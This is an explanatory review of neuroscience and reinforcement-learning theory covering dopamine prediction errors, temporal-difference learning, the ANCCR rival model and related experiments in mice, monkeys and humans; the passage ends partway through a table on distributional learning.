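# Human reward learning: how the dopamine system works with the brain's other learning systems, and what that implies for AI training

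## The dopamine system and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reward learning, people and other animals change what they do based on how well their earlier actions turned out. Dopamine, a chemical that a small group of midbrain neurons releases into much of the rest of the brain, plays a central part. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have often described the dopamine system with mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines learn by trial and error. AI researchers, in turn, have used comparisons with dopamine to explain how their systems are trained. But people also learn from rewards by holding recent results in mind, planning ahead, recalling particular occasions and forming habits.

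The term "reinforcement learning" also means different things in different fields, as Anne Collins notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Psychologists use it for a kind of behaviour, learning to make choices that bring more reward and less punishment. AI researchers use it for a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them, and neuroscientists use it for a particular brain circuit. A person can show the behaviour without using one of these algorithms, or by relying on brain regions outside the circuit, so evidence for reinforcement learning in one sense is not necessarily evidence for it in another.

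### From the law of effect to the delta rule

Around 1900 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by working a latch or pulling a loop of string. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it hit on the right movement by accident. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped away and the cat escaped faster. Thorndike summed this up in his law of effect: responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly tied to the situation, and so more likely to recur there, while responses followed by discomfort become less likely. The law doesn't require the animal to understand how the latch works. It also doesn't specify how much each success strengthens a response, or whether the hundredth should strengthen it as much as the first.

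The delta rule supplies the missing quantities. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, trace it to the early models of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose someone expects a lunch worth 4 on a ten-point scale and gets one worth 8. With a learning rate of 0.25, the new estimate is 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5. A second lunch worth 8 moves it to 5.75, and the steps keep shrinking as the estimate nears 8, so that by the hundredth such lunch the prediction error is almost zero.

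The estimate is in effect a weighted average of past rewards. At a learning rate of 0.25, the latest reward makes up 25% of it, the one before about 19%, and the one before that about 14%. A higher rate follows changes faster but lets a single unusual reward shift the estimate a lot. Bech and colleagues note that a learner using such an average cannot learn that one cue predicts a second cue, which in turn predicts a reward, something animals learn readily. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, introduced by the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, solves this with an error that compares estimates of future reward from one moment to the next.

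### Reward, value, policy, actor and critic

Suppose a woman in a new job chooses every day between the canteen downstairs and a café ten minutes' walk away. The *reward* is a signal of how good the present outcome is, and it drives her learning. The term refers to this role in learning rather than to a feeling, so a chess program has rewards too. The *reward function* is the rule that turns situations into reward. Somebody wrote the program's reward function in a few lines of code. Some of the woman's is innate, such as the response to sugar or to pain, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists money, new information and simply reaching a goal among the things that can reinforce behaviour. It adds that researchers have usually taken the reward function for granted and studied the algorithm, although the same algorithm would behave very differently with a different reward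 function.

*Value* is the learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation or an action. Halfway to the café in the rain, the woman is getting no reward at all, yet her situation has a high value, because a good lunch is near. Formally, value is the expected sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the value of the present moment.

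Her *policy* is the set of tendencies that determine which action she takes. For example, she might go to the café on nine days out of ten and to the canteen on the tenth. The canteen days are worse for her on average, but without them she would never find out that the canteen had hired a better cook. Reinforcement learning theorists call this exploration, and most of their algorithms need some of it.

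A learner can derive its policy directly from its values by always taking the action with the highest value. The actor–critic design separates the policy from the values. The *critic* estimates value and supplies the prediction error, while the *actor* holds the policy and chooses actions. If the critic's estimate for lunch is 6, and the actor picks the canteen and gets a lunch worth 9, the prediction error is +3. The critic then raises its estimate of the value of lunchtime, and the actor becomes more likely to pick the canteen. Doya (1999), in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia*, wrote the actor's adjustment as the product of the prediction error, the amount by which the action departed from its usual level, and the activity of the inputs that described the situation. An unusual choice that turns out well therefore gets a large boost, while a routine one gets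 hardly any, and inputs that were inactive at the time get no credit.

### The anatomy, by function

Most of the dopamine neurons relevant to reward learning lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. According to Bech and colleagues, dopamine neurons make up only about 60% of the neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and most of the others are inhibitory. The dopamine neurons project mainly to the striatum, which is the input region of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that help select actions. Those in the substantia nigra project to the upper (dorsal) striatum, and those in the ventral tegmental area project mainly to the lower (ventral) striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

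The striatum also receives strong excitatory input from the cortex and the thalamus, which brings signals about the current situation to the same cells that dopamine reaches. In one of the two main classes of striatal output neuron, which carry different dopamine receptors, an input's connection to the neuron can strengthen for many hours if the two fire together while dopamine is high. A reward comes after the action that earned it, but the dopamine can arrive slightly late and still have this effect. In slices of brain tissue, the physiologist Haruo Kasai and his colleagues found that dopamine strengthened a connection when it arrived up to one second after the paired firing. That is long enough for a mouse that licks a spout and gets water, but far too short for a person who decides to walk to a café and gets lunch ten minutes later. This is one reason why a learner needs values as well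 as rewards. The smell at the café door can produce a prediction error long before the food does.

Several other regions supply information to the striatum and the dopamine neurons. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, holds information for immediate use and supports planning. Its lower part, the orbitofrontal cortex, helps to represent what particular outcomes are worth, and together with the hippocampus it seems to contribute to a map of the current task. The hippocampus is also essential for memory of events. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* showed that dopamine neurons in rats need the hippocampus to adjust their firing to what the animal expects. The amygdala links sights and sounds to the threats or rewards that tend to follow them.

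The hypothalamus and the brainstem regulate hunger, thirst, temperature and other bodily needs, and control many innate reactions, so they are the natural place to look for the inborn part of the reward function. The review *Hormones and Neuropeptide Receptor Heteromers in the Ventral Tegmental Area* describes how electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rodents eat voraciously, even when they are full, and how they will press a lever for more stimulation. The lateral hypothalamus also sends more fibres to the ventral tegmental area than any other part of the hypothalamus.

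None of these labels is exclusive. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice as they turned a wheel to move an image and earn water. They found neurons that responded to the reward across essentially the whole brain. Some of these responses may reflect licking and swallowing, so they do not show that a region learns from reward, but they are a reason not to look for reward in only one place.

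### Doya's three kinds of learning

Doya, a computational neuroscientist, was writing when researchers were giving up the view that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia serve only movement. Both seemed to take part in almost everything. He proposed classifying brain structures by how they learn instead of by what they are for, and assigned supervised learning to the cerebellum, reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia and unsupervised learning to the cerebral cortex. These kinds of learning differ in their teaching signal. In supervised learning, the signal is an error that shows how far each output missed and in which direction. In reinforcement learning, it is a single number for how well things went, which doesn't show what would have been better. Unsupervised learning has no teaching signal and picks up the regularities in its input.

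Doya based his case for the cerebellum on its wiring. Each Purkinje cell receives roughly 200,000 inputs from parallel fibres and only one from a climbing fibre. The climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, for instance when the image slips across the retina during an eye movement. Its firing weakens the parallel-fibre inputs that were active at that moment. His case for the basal ganglia relied on the dopamine recordings and on earlier suggestions that one compartment of the striatum works as the critic and another as the actor. In the cortex, connections strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together, and what a neuron responds to depends heavily on the animal's experience. In his overall account, the cortex represents the situation, the basal ganglia evaluate it and select an action, and the cerebellum predicts the action's outcome.

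Neuroscientists now treat Doya's account as a useful first approximation, and the cerebellar part has held up least well. Doya assumed that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia had no direct connections. Anatomists have since traced short pathways between them in both directions, and physiologists have found climbing fibres that respond to rewards and to cues for rewards. Some of these fibres fire more both when an outcome is better than expected and when it is worse, so they do not simply duplicate the dopamine signal. Nicholas, Amlang and colleagues, in *The role of the cerebellum in learning to predict reward*, compared 19 people with cerebellar ataxia, a disorder of coordination, with 57 healthy people. The patients were profoundly impaired at learning about rewards by trial and error, but they could still predict a reward by remembering a particular earlier event. Berlijn, Huvermann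 and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors*, also found a deficit in patients with cerebellar degeneration. However, earlier patient studies disagreed with one another, and some ataxias also damage other regions, so it is too soon to call the cerebellum necessary for this kind of learning.

Doya's view of the cortex has had better support. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice running through virtual corridors. Some mice got water in one corridor, while others saw the same walls for about as long without any reward. Most of the changes in the cortex were the same in both groups and did not appear in mice that had seen only plain gratings, so they came from seeing the pictures, not from the reward or the running. The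 exception was in a group of areas at the front of the visual cortex, where only the rewarded mice developed a signal that anticipated reward. Reward may have some effect even in the primary visual cortex, as *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (Henschke, Dylda and colleagues, 2020) reported in mice.

### What each method can show

Electrodes can record the firing of a single neuron to the millisecond, but in the early monkey experiments, researchers had to infer from indirect signs that the cells were dopamine neurons. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory removed most of that doubt in mice by giving only dopamine neurons a light-sensitive channel, so a neuron that fires promptly when a flash of blue light reaches it must be one of them. Fluorescent sensors now make dopamine visible where the axons release it, which matters because different parts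 of the striatum get different signals.

Recordings of this kind show only what dopamine activity correlates with. To test what dopamine does, experimenters have to change its activity, which they can do with the same light-sensitive channel. Bech and colleagues describe mice that learned to press a lever when the only result was a burst of activity in their own dopamine neurons. Some kept pressing even when they also received a foot shock. When an action led to suppression of the neurons, mice avoided it. These results are strong evidence that a burst of dopamine is enough to reinforce an action, but weaker evidence about what the natural signal represents, because the light activates many neurons at once in a way that ordinary experience may never do.

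Researchers can seldom do any of this in people. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active, and it cannot distinguish dopamine from other causes of that activity. PET can detect dopamine release by using a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for its receptors, but a scan takes many minutes and combines everything that happens in that time. The two methods work better together. The review *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes an experiment in which people whose PET scans showed more dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens also had more activity in the midbrain and ventral striatum on functional MRI while they played for money.

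Researchers can use drugs to test whether dopamine has a causal role in learning. Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, gave volunteers either a placebo or a drug that acts on the dopamine system, and scanned them while they learned to predict rewards that varied in size. But a pill acts for hours and all over the brain, so if it changes someone's choices, it may equally have done so by affecting learning, motivation or working memory.

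Researchers have recorded directly from the substantia nigra of people receiving electrode implants for Parkinson's disease while they played a gambling game, as *A computational approach to “free will” constrained by the games we play* describes. But Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so these patients' brains are unusual. *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning* (Sands, Batten and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first rapid dopamine measurements in healthy people, taken from the lining of the nose. As the volunteers learned, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, much as in animals. These measurements don't show how closely dopamine in the nose follows dopamine in the striatum.

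Most of what we know about dopamine at the level of cells comes from mice and monkeys. The animals are usually thirsty and work for drops of liquid over hundreds of trials, whereas people in experiments have typically been told the rules beforehand and can reason about them. Results can also differ between the two species. For example, the dopamine response to a fully predicted reward disappears in monkeys but usually only shrinks in mice, perhaps because mice judge time less exactly or have had less training.

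## The reward prediction error and the dispute over it

The delta rule compares a reward with an estimate once, when the reward arrives. The temporal-difference (TD) error makes a comparison at every moment, and it covers changes in the outlook as well as rewards:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this step, V(now) is the estimated value of the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the estimated value of the one it is entering, and γ is the discount factor. The formula follows from the definition of value as the discounted sum of all future rewards. By that definition, the value of this moment must equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next moment. If the two sides differ, an estimate is off, and the learner can correct it immediately. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) points out that without this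 shortcut, a learner would have to wait for every reward in the trial and remember which estimates to adjust.

### A worked example

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows it. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. We treat the silence before the tone as worth 0 because the learner can't predict when the tone will come. Each trial produces two errors. At the tone, δ = 0 + V(tone) − 0. At the juice, the learner expects no further reward, so δ = 1 + 0 − V(tone), and it adds half of this error to V(tone) for the next trial. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

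| Trial | Tone's value at the start | Error at the tone | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The omission halves the tone's value, to about 0.44. On the rewarded trials, the two errors always add up to 1. Learning moves the surprise from the juice to the tone but doesn't remove it, because the learner still can't predict the tone.

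Now suppose that, before any omission, a light starts to precede the tone. On its first appearance the light is worth nothing and the tone is worth 0.875, so the error at the tone is 0.875. The light's value therefore rises to about 0.44 before any juice arrives on that trial, which is how a TD learner picks up a chain of cues.

### From monkeys to teleported mice

Schultz and colleagues described experiments in which monkeys got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, though nothing in between marked the time.

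The first and last rows of the table have the same pattern. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, studied what happens in between by recording dopamine neurons while monkeys were still learning which pictures led to juice, and concluded that the neurons seemed to track the error as it changed. The size of the response doesn't match the size of the error exactly, because dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest and their firing rate can fall much less than it can rise.

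Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded, all in much the same way. They responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, but a puff of air on the hand had no such effect. This fits a signal that carries to the rest of the brain how much better things are than expected, but not what has happened. Novel sights and sounds also activated the neurons for the first few presentations, which the formula doesn't explain without additions.

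The model also needed a way to keep time. Schultz and colleagues assumed that a cue starts a series of internal signals, one for each time step, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this. Theorists have since tried many other ways of dividing an animal's experience into states, and much of the current dispute is about how freely they may choose among them.

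Value rises when a cue appears, so the neurons' response to a cue could reflect either the new value or the change in value. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter defending the TD account, describes a test of this from its author's laboratory. Mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters occasionally teleported them. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose briefly when the mice were teleported closer to the reward and fell briefly when they were teleported further away, though no reward had arrived in either case. Dopamine followed the change in value, as the V(next) − V(now) part of the formula requires.

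### Where the subtraction happens

Recordings like these don't show which cells do the subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified form of the process. Their mice smelled an odour and then, instead of water, got a flash of light that released about as much dopamine in the lateral nucleus accumbens as a drop of water would. With training, dopamine there began to rise at the odour and to dip when the researchers left out the flash. The odour also came to excite striatal neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor, but not those with the D2 receptor. The D1 neurons didn't respond to the dopamine itself, but behaved as if they stored a value that the dopamine had set by acting as the error signal.

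The researchers then tested the loop in the other direction by stimulating D1 neurons in untrained mice, in seven patterns, and measuring dopamine. Two seconds of steady stimulation made dopamine jump at the start and drop at the end, whereas it would have stayed raised throughout if the dopamine neurons had simply passed on their input. A pattern that built up slowly and then stopped gave a small rise and a large dip, while one that began at full strength and faded gave a burst followed by a long dip. The D1 neurons' own activity followed the stimulation, so the conversion must take place between them and the dopamine neurons. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, so the initial burst probably travels through an intermediate cell that they switch off, though nobody has yet traced the route.

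The steady patterns also provided evidence about γ. While stimulation is constant, V(now) and V(next) are equal and there is no reward, so δ = γV − V, which is zero if γ is 1 and negative if γ is smaller. Dopamine did settle below its baseline, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. From such responses, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away would count for about 0.2% of its full value, which makes it hard to explain why an animal waits for a reward, let alone why a person walks ten minutes to a café. They note another laboratory's estimate of about 0.9, which would raise the figure to 35%. Dopamine neurons may well differ in their discount factors, and learned values for the intermediate steps can help explain behavior aimed at more distant rewards.

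The same group checked that the nucleus accumbens does this job with real rewards. They silenced it with a drug while thirsty mice smelled an odour that predicted water. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew sharply, but the response to unexpected water stayed the same. The formula gives this result if the drug removes V(odour).

This is the best evidence so far that a TD-like computation is built into the dopamine system, but the effects were small. In the artificial task, the learned responses to the odour were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, and the only change in behaviour was some extra facial movement. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who took no part in the work, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that evidence of changed choices would strengthen the case. Another,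 Nathaniel Daw, noted that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value, r, which the loop takes as an input.

Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, did study choices, using mice that turned a wheel left or right. One direction led to a sound 70% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the two sides swapped without warning. After the sound, the mouse could lick a spout to receive a one-second burst of stimulation to its dopamine neurons. The mice adjusted their choices when the sides swapped. In the striatum, the activity of about a fifth of the recorded neurons varied with the current value of turning one way or the other, as estimated from the mouse's recent choices and outcomes. Since the experiment offered no food or drink, dopamine activity must be enough to create such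 value signals.

Unexpectedly, only 13.6% of neurons in the nucleus accumbens carried action values, compared with 27.3% in the middle part of the dorsal striatum, even though the nucleus accumbens receives most of the dopamine from the ventral tegmental area. The mice were also working for the sound rather than for the stimulation. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that these dopamine neurons reinforce choices indirectly, by making a stimulus valuable, and that the stimulus then reinforces the action that leads to it. This is compatible with Campbell and colleagues' loop, because neurons throughout the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, did learn to respond to the sound. But it rules out the simplest picture, in which each pulse of dopamine directly reinforces whatever the animal has just done. The results are also an early sign that dopamine has different functions in different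 parts of the striatum.

### The evidence in people

The evidence in humans is thinner. Montague et al. (1996) used the theory to predict how people would choose in a simple card game. Since then, many functional MRI studies have fitted a learning model to people's choices, calculated the prediction error on each trial, and found that activity in the ventral striatum rises and falls with it. These studies show that the human brain tracks prediction errors, but the signal need not be dopamine, since Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, lists some neurons of the striatum among those that carry such errors. The few recordings from the substantia nigra of patients with Parkinson's disease provide more direct evidence about dopamine. Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues reported in 2009 that cells that were probably dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected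 losses, while their firing differed little between expected wins and expected losses.

To test whether dopamine causes reward learning in humans, researchers have mostly used L-DOPA, which neurons convert into dopamine. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had volunteers learn which symbols tended to win or lose them money. Those who had taken L-DOPA won more than those who had taken haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and they had larger error signals in the striatum. The drugs did not affect how well people avoided losses. For years this study was the standard citation for the claim that dopamine drives reward learning in humans.

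That finding has not held up well. In 2023 Karima Chakroun and colleagues gave 31 men L-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo on separate occasions, and found little evidence for either the learning effect or the change in the error signal. Instead, both drugs made the men commit to a choice on less evidence. The two studies used different doses and designs, so the newer one doesn't simply overturn the older, but its drugs changed choices without clearly changing learning. The drug experiment by Diederen and colleagues also had mixed results. A dopamine blocker made error signals adjust less to how variable the rewards were, but a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors had no significant effect.

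Someone who expects a shock worth −1 and doesn't get it has a prediction error of 0 − (−1) = +1, the same as for an unexpected reward worth +1. Consistent with this, Nio et al. (2026), in *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, found that the two regions interact when an expected unpleasant outcome fails to arrive. But *Dopamine and fear memory formation in the human amygdala* combined PET and functional MRI and showed that people also release dopamine in the amygdala and striatum while learning to fear something. The more they released, the stronger their fear responses were. These results would not be expected if dopamine signaled only outcomes that were better than expected.

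None of these studies can distinguish the TD account from its main rival, because the two make nearly the same predictions in such simple tasks.

### Learning backwards from the reward

The rival theory dates from 2022, when Jeong et al. argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine does not signal prediction errors at all. Their model, from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, is called adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. An essay in its favour, The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, gives the example of someone who eats at a new restaurant, falls ill, thinks back to what might have caused it, and avoids the restaurant from then on. The person made no prediction on the way in and learned by working backwards from the illness.

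A TD learner estimates how much reward follows a cue. An ANCCR learner estimates how often the cue came before the reward, and turns this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and 10 rewards arrive, each after a tone. The probability that a tone preceded a given reward, P(cue | reward), is then 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the probability that a reward follows a tone is 1 × 0.1, or 10%. The learner updates P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of tones and rewards continuously.

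In this account, a burst of dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back at what preceded it. Unexpected juice triggers a burst. Once the animal has learned that a tone leads to juice, the tone triggers a burst too, and juice that the tone fully explains no longer does. This account therefore also predicts that the burst moves from juice to tone, so the original monkey recordings cannot distinguish between the two models.

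The essay also criticizes how TD learning is tested. TD learning is a family of models, and a theorist who can freely choose how the animal divides its experience into states can nearly always find one that fits. The essay cites dopamine ramps, slow rises in dopamine on the way to a reward, as a case the theory could explain only with a special addition. If every success supports the whole family but every failure counts against only one model, no experiment can count against TD learning. The objection is fair, but it applies to any model that its defenders are willing to extend.

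### Ten times the gap, a tenth of the trials

The most striking result on ANCCR's side is about the pace of learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone followed by a drop of sugar water. The only difference between the groups was the wait before the next trial. With a minute between trials, mice needed 94 trials before they began to lick in anticipation. With ten minutes, they needed 8.8. The same thing happened at other gaps:

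| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The last column hardly changes for intervals up to ten minutes. Mice in the ten-minute group received pairings a tenth as often as mice in the one-minute group, but learned in the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 3.6 trials in the ten-minute group and 36 in the one-minute group. The rule breaks down at an interval of an hour, where it predicts learning in 1.3 trials.

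Teachers have long known that spaced study beats cramming, but an exact proportion between the time separating rewards and the learning from each one is a more specific claim. A delta rule or TD learner with a fixed learning rate takes a set number of trials to learn, and the time between them hardly matters. In ANCCR the proportion follows from Bayes' rule. The calculation multiplies the backward-looking figure and the overall rates, so they have to describe the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is about an hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate when there are 60 rewards and about a sixth when there are 6. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, Namboodiri said his team had expected the first experiments to prove this prediction wrong, which makes the result more persuasive than if they had built the model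 to fit it.

Burke and colleagues ruled out most of the simpler explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that got fifty, so the number of rewards per day was not the reason. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards didn't help. When trials were ten minutes apart, extra tones in the gaps didn't slow learning. Unannounced drops of chocolate milk in the gaps slowed it only a little, to 12 trials, whereas under the rule it would have taken about 27 if all rewards counted alike. Learning speed seems to depend mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

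The oddest test left out half of the rewards. The tone still came every minute, but the sugar water came every two minutes on average. These mice learned after 45 rewards, or 87 tones. Mice that got a reward every time needed about as many tones, so leaving out half of the rewards made no difference to how soon the mice learned. But the mice that got fewer rewards ended up licking less.

The experiment is far stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors. Burke and colleagues scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. ANCCR was more than 10²¹ times better supported than a standard TD model, but only about 16 times better supported than a TD model whose learning rate they had made proportional to the gap between rewards. The modified TD model still needed somewhat too much training at the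 long gaps, and it got the size of the trained dopamine response wrong. TD learning also doesn't explain why the learning rate should follow the gap.

The dips that follow a missing reward are hard for both sides to explain. In the worked example, a tone worth 0.5 produces an error of −0.5 the first time the juice fails to come, so the burst and the dip should develop together. In the mice that got half of the rewards, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 omissions and the dips only after 107. This fits ANCCR, in which an omission means nothing until the animal has firmly learned to connect tone and reward. But according to the essay defending TD learning, fully trained animals have deeper dips when the missing reward was more likely, say 90% instead of 10%. ANCCR needs further assumptions to produce this pattern, which follows automatically from a prediction error.

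### Extra water, with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found a case where the two models make clearly different predictions. Their mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. On other trials, nothing happened. The researchers then gave water on most of these blank trials. One group got the extra water without warning, while another got the same amount a few seconds after a new odour, C.

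The unannounced water reduced both the mice's licking and their dopamine response to odour A. The announced water left the licking unchanged and reduced the dopamine response much less. The usual measure of contingency, the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it, is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both groups, so it can't account for the difference. ANCCR can't either, because it starts by comparing how often A precedes a reward with how often A occurs overall, and those figures are also nearly the same in both groups. Qian and colleagues ran the model with 21,000 combinations of parameters, and none reproduced the observed pattern.

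The TD explanation depends on the value of waiting between trials. The error at odour A is γV(after A) − V(waiting). Suppose these two terms start at 0.6 and 0.1, so the error is 0.5. If water may now arrive at any moment, the value of waiting rises to perhaps 0.3, and the error at A drops to 0.3. If odour C always comes first, a waiting mouse is always at least a few seconds from water, so discounting keeps the value of waiting lower, at perhaps 0.2, and the error at A is 0.4.

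But several TD models failed here. A model that gave no value to waiting predicted no change. One with a perfect clock predicted nearly the same drop in both groups. One that treated the whole wait as a single state worked only if mice discounted the future more steeply than earlier studies had found. The model that succeeded assumed that a waiting mouse is unsure how far off the next trial is and expects it more and more as the wait goes on. Someone who already suspects TD theorists of choosing states to fit the data would see this as a good example.

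Qian and colleagues have two answers. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking after an odour that meant no reward and then slowly started again, as they would if their expectation of reward were rising. More importantly, the researchers trained small artificial neural networks with the TD error, using only the odours and the water as input. The networks matched the mice's dopamine responses and developed internal states much like those the researchers had designed by hand. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, interpreted the study as reaffirming the TD account against its recent challengers.

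In a reply from Namboodiri's laboratory, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mice partly treated odours A and C as the same. If so, an "A-like" odour still preceded every drop of announced water, and this protected the memory of A. As evidence, they note that the mice in the earlier study learned about odour C unusually fast. With this addition, ANCCR fits the data. The addition is plausible, but ANCCR's supporters criticise TD theory for the same practice of adding new parts after an unwelcome result.

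### Which experiment would separate them

The dispute is hard to settle partly because the two sides are mostly strong on different questions. The TD account better explains what dopamine neurons compute from moment to moment, since the teleport experiment and the D1 loop both show a signal that follows the change in value. According to the essay that describes the teleport experiment, ANCCR doesn't reproduce its result, although Jeong and her colleagues had claimed that it did. Namboodiri told Mesa that the D1 loop does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because his model also involves a difference between the present state and the previous one. ANCCR better explains how much an animal learns from each experience, because it predicted the effect of spacing in advance. Each side could be right about its own question if dopamine neurons signal something very close to a TD error and the learning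 rate depends on how rare rewards are.

The models do differ on what happens to the memory of a cue while the cue is absent. In the simplest TD model, the memory doesn't change, because an error changes only the values of situations that the animal has just been in. In ANCCR, every reward that arrives without the cue weakens the memory. Jeong and colleagues tested this difference in their 2026 study. Mice first learned that tones A and B each brought sugar water half the time. For five days they then heard only A, without reward, until they no longer licked for it. Then they heard only B, still with its reward, for several days. After a last stage in which neither tone brought reward, both began to bring it again. The mice relearned B quickly but A slowly, as if the rewards on the B days had erased what they knew about A. Mice that had gone through the unrewarded stages without the rewarded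 B days relearned both tones quickly. In a related experiment, where unrewarded A trials and rewarded B trials alternated, the memory of A survived if the researchers suppressed dopamine at the moment of reward.

They also cite work by Burwell and colleagues, who removed the dopamine dip that occurs when an expected reward is missing and found that mice stopped responding to the cue sooner. If the dip is a negative error that lowers the cue's value, the mice should have taken longer to stop. This is probably the hardest finding for the TD account to explain.

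The erasure result is also hard for TD to explain, but it isn't decisive yet. It comes from the laboratory that devised ANCCR. A TD theorist could also reply that the mice had learned to recognise a new situation, in which only B is rewarded, and assumed they were back in it as soon as B was rewarded again. Jeong and colleagues tested several models in which animals infer hidden situations, and argue that no model of this kind can explain the result, but TD theorists have not yet built their own best version.

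A cleaner test would be to repeat Qian and colleagues' experiment with a much shorter delay between odour C and the water. Their TD model predicts that the dopamine response to odour A would then fall nearly as far as it does with unannounced water, because with hardly any delay, announced water is worth almost as much to a waiting mouse. If the response to A is instead preserved because the mice confuse A with C, a shorter delay should make little difference, since C still comes before every extra drop. For the result to count, both laboratories would have to fix their models and parameters before anyone collected the data.

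## Different dopamine signals and the formation of habits

Experimenters usually test both of these theories as if dopamine sent the same single number to every target at once. Early monkey recordings encouraged this view because most of the neurons responded similarly. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes later evidence against it. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions differ in their genetic profiles and in when they fire, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error. The clearest prediction error signals come from neurons projecting from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens, but the signal varies even among these neurons.

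### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Suppose a cue comes before either 0 or 10 drops of water, with equal chances. A learner using the delta rule ends up expecting about 5. Distributional reinforcement learning, a technique from AI research, uses many learners and makes each react differently to good and bad surprises. One might adjust its estimate by 0.4 times the error when the error is positive, but by only 0.1 times the error when it is negative. Its estimate settles around 8, because at that point getting 10 drops raises it by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and getting none lowers it by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The last column of the table shows what happens if 5 drops arrive unexpectedly.

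| Learner | Rate for positive errors | Rate for negative errors | Estimate | Error for 5 drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8 | −3 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
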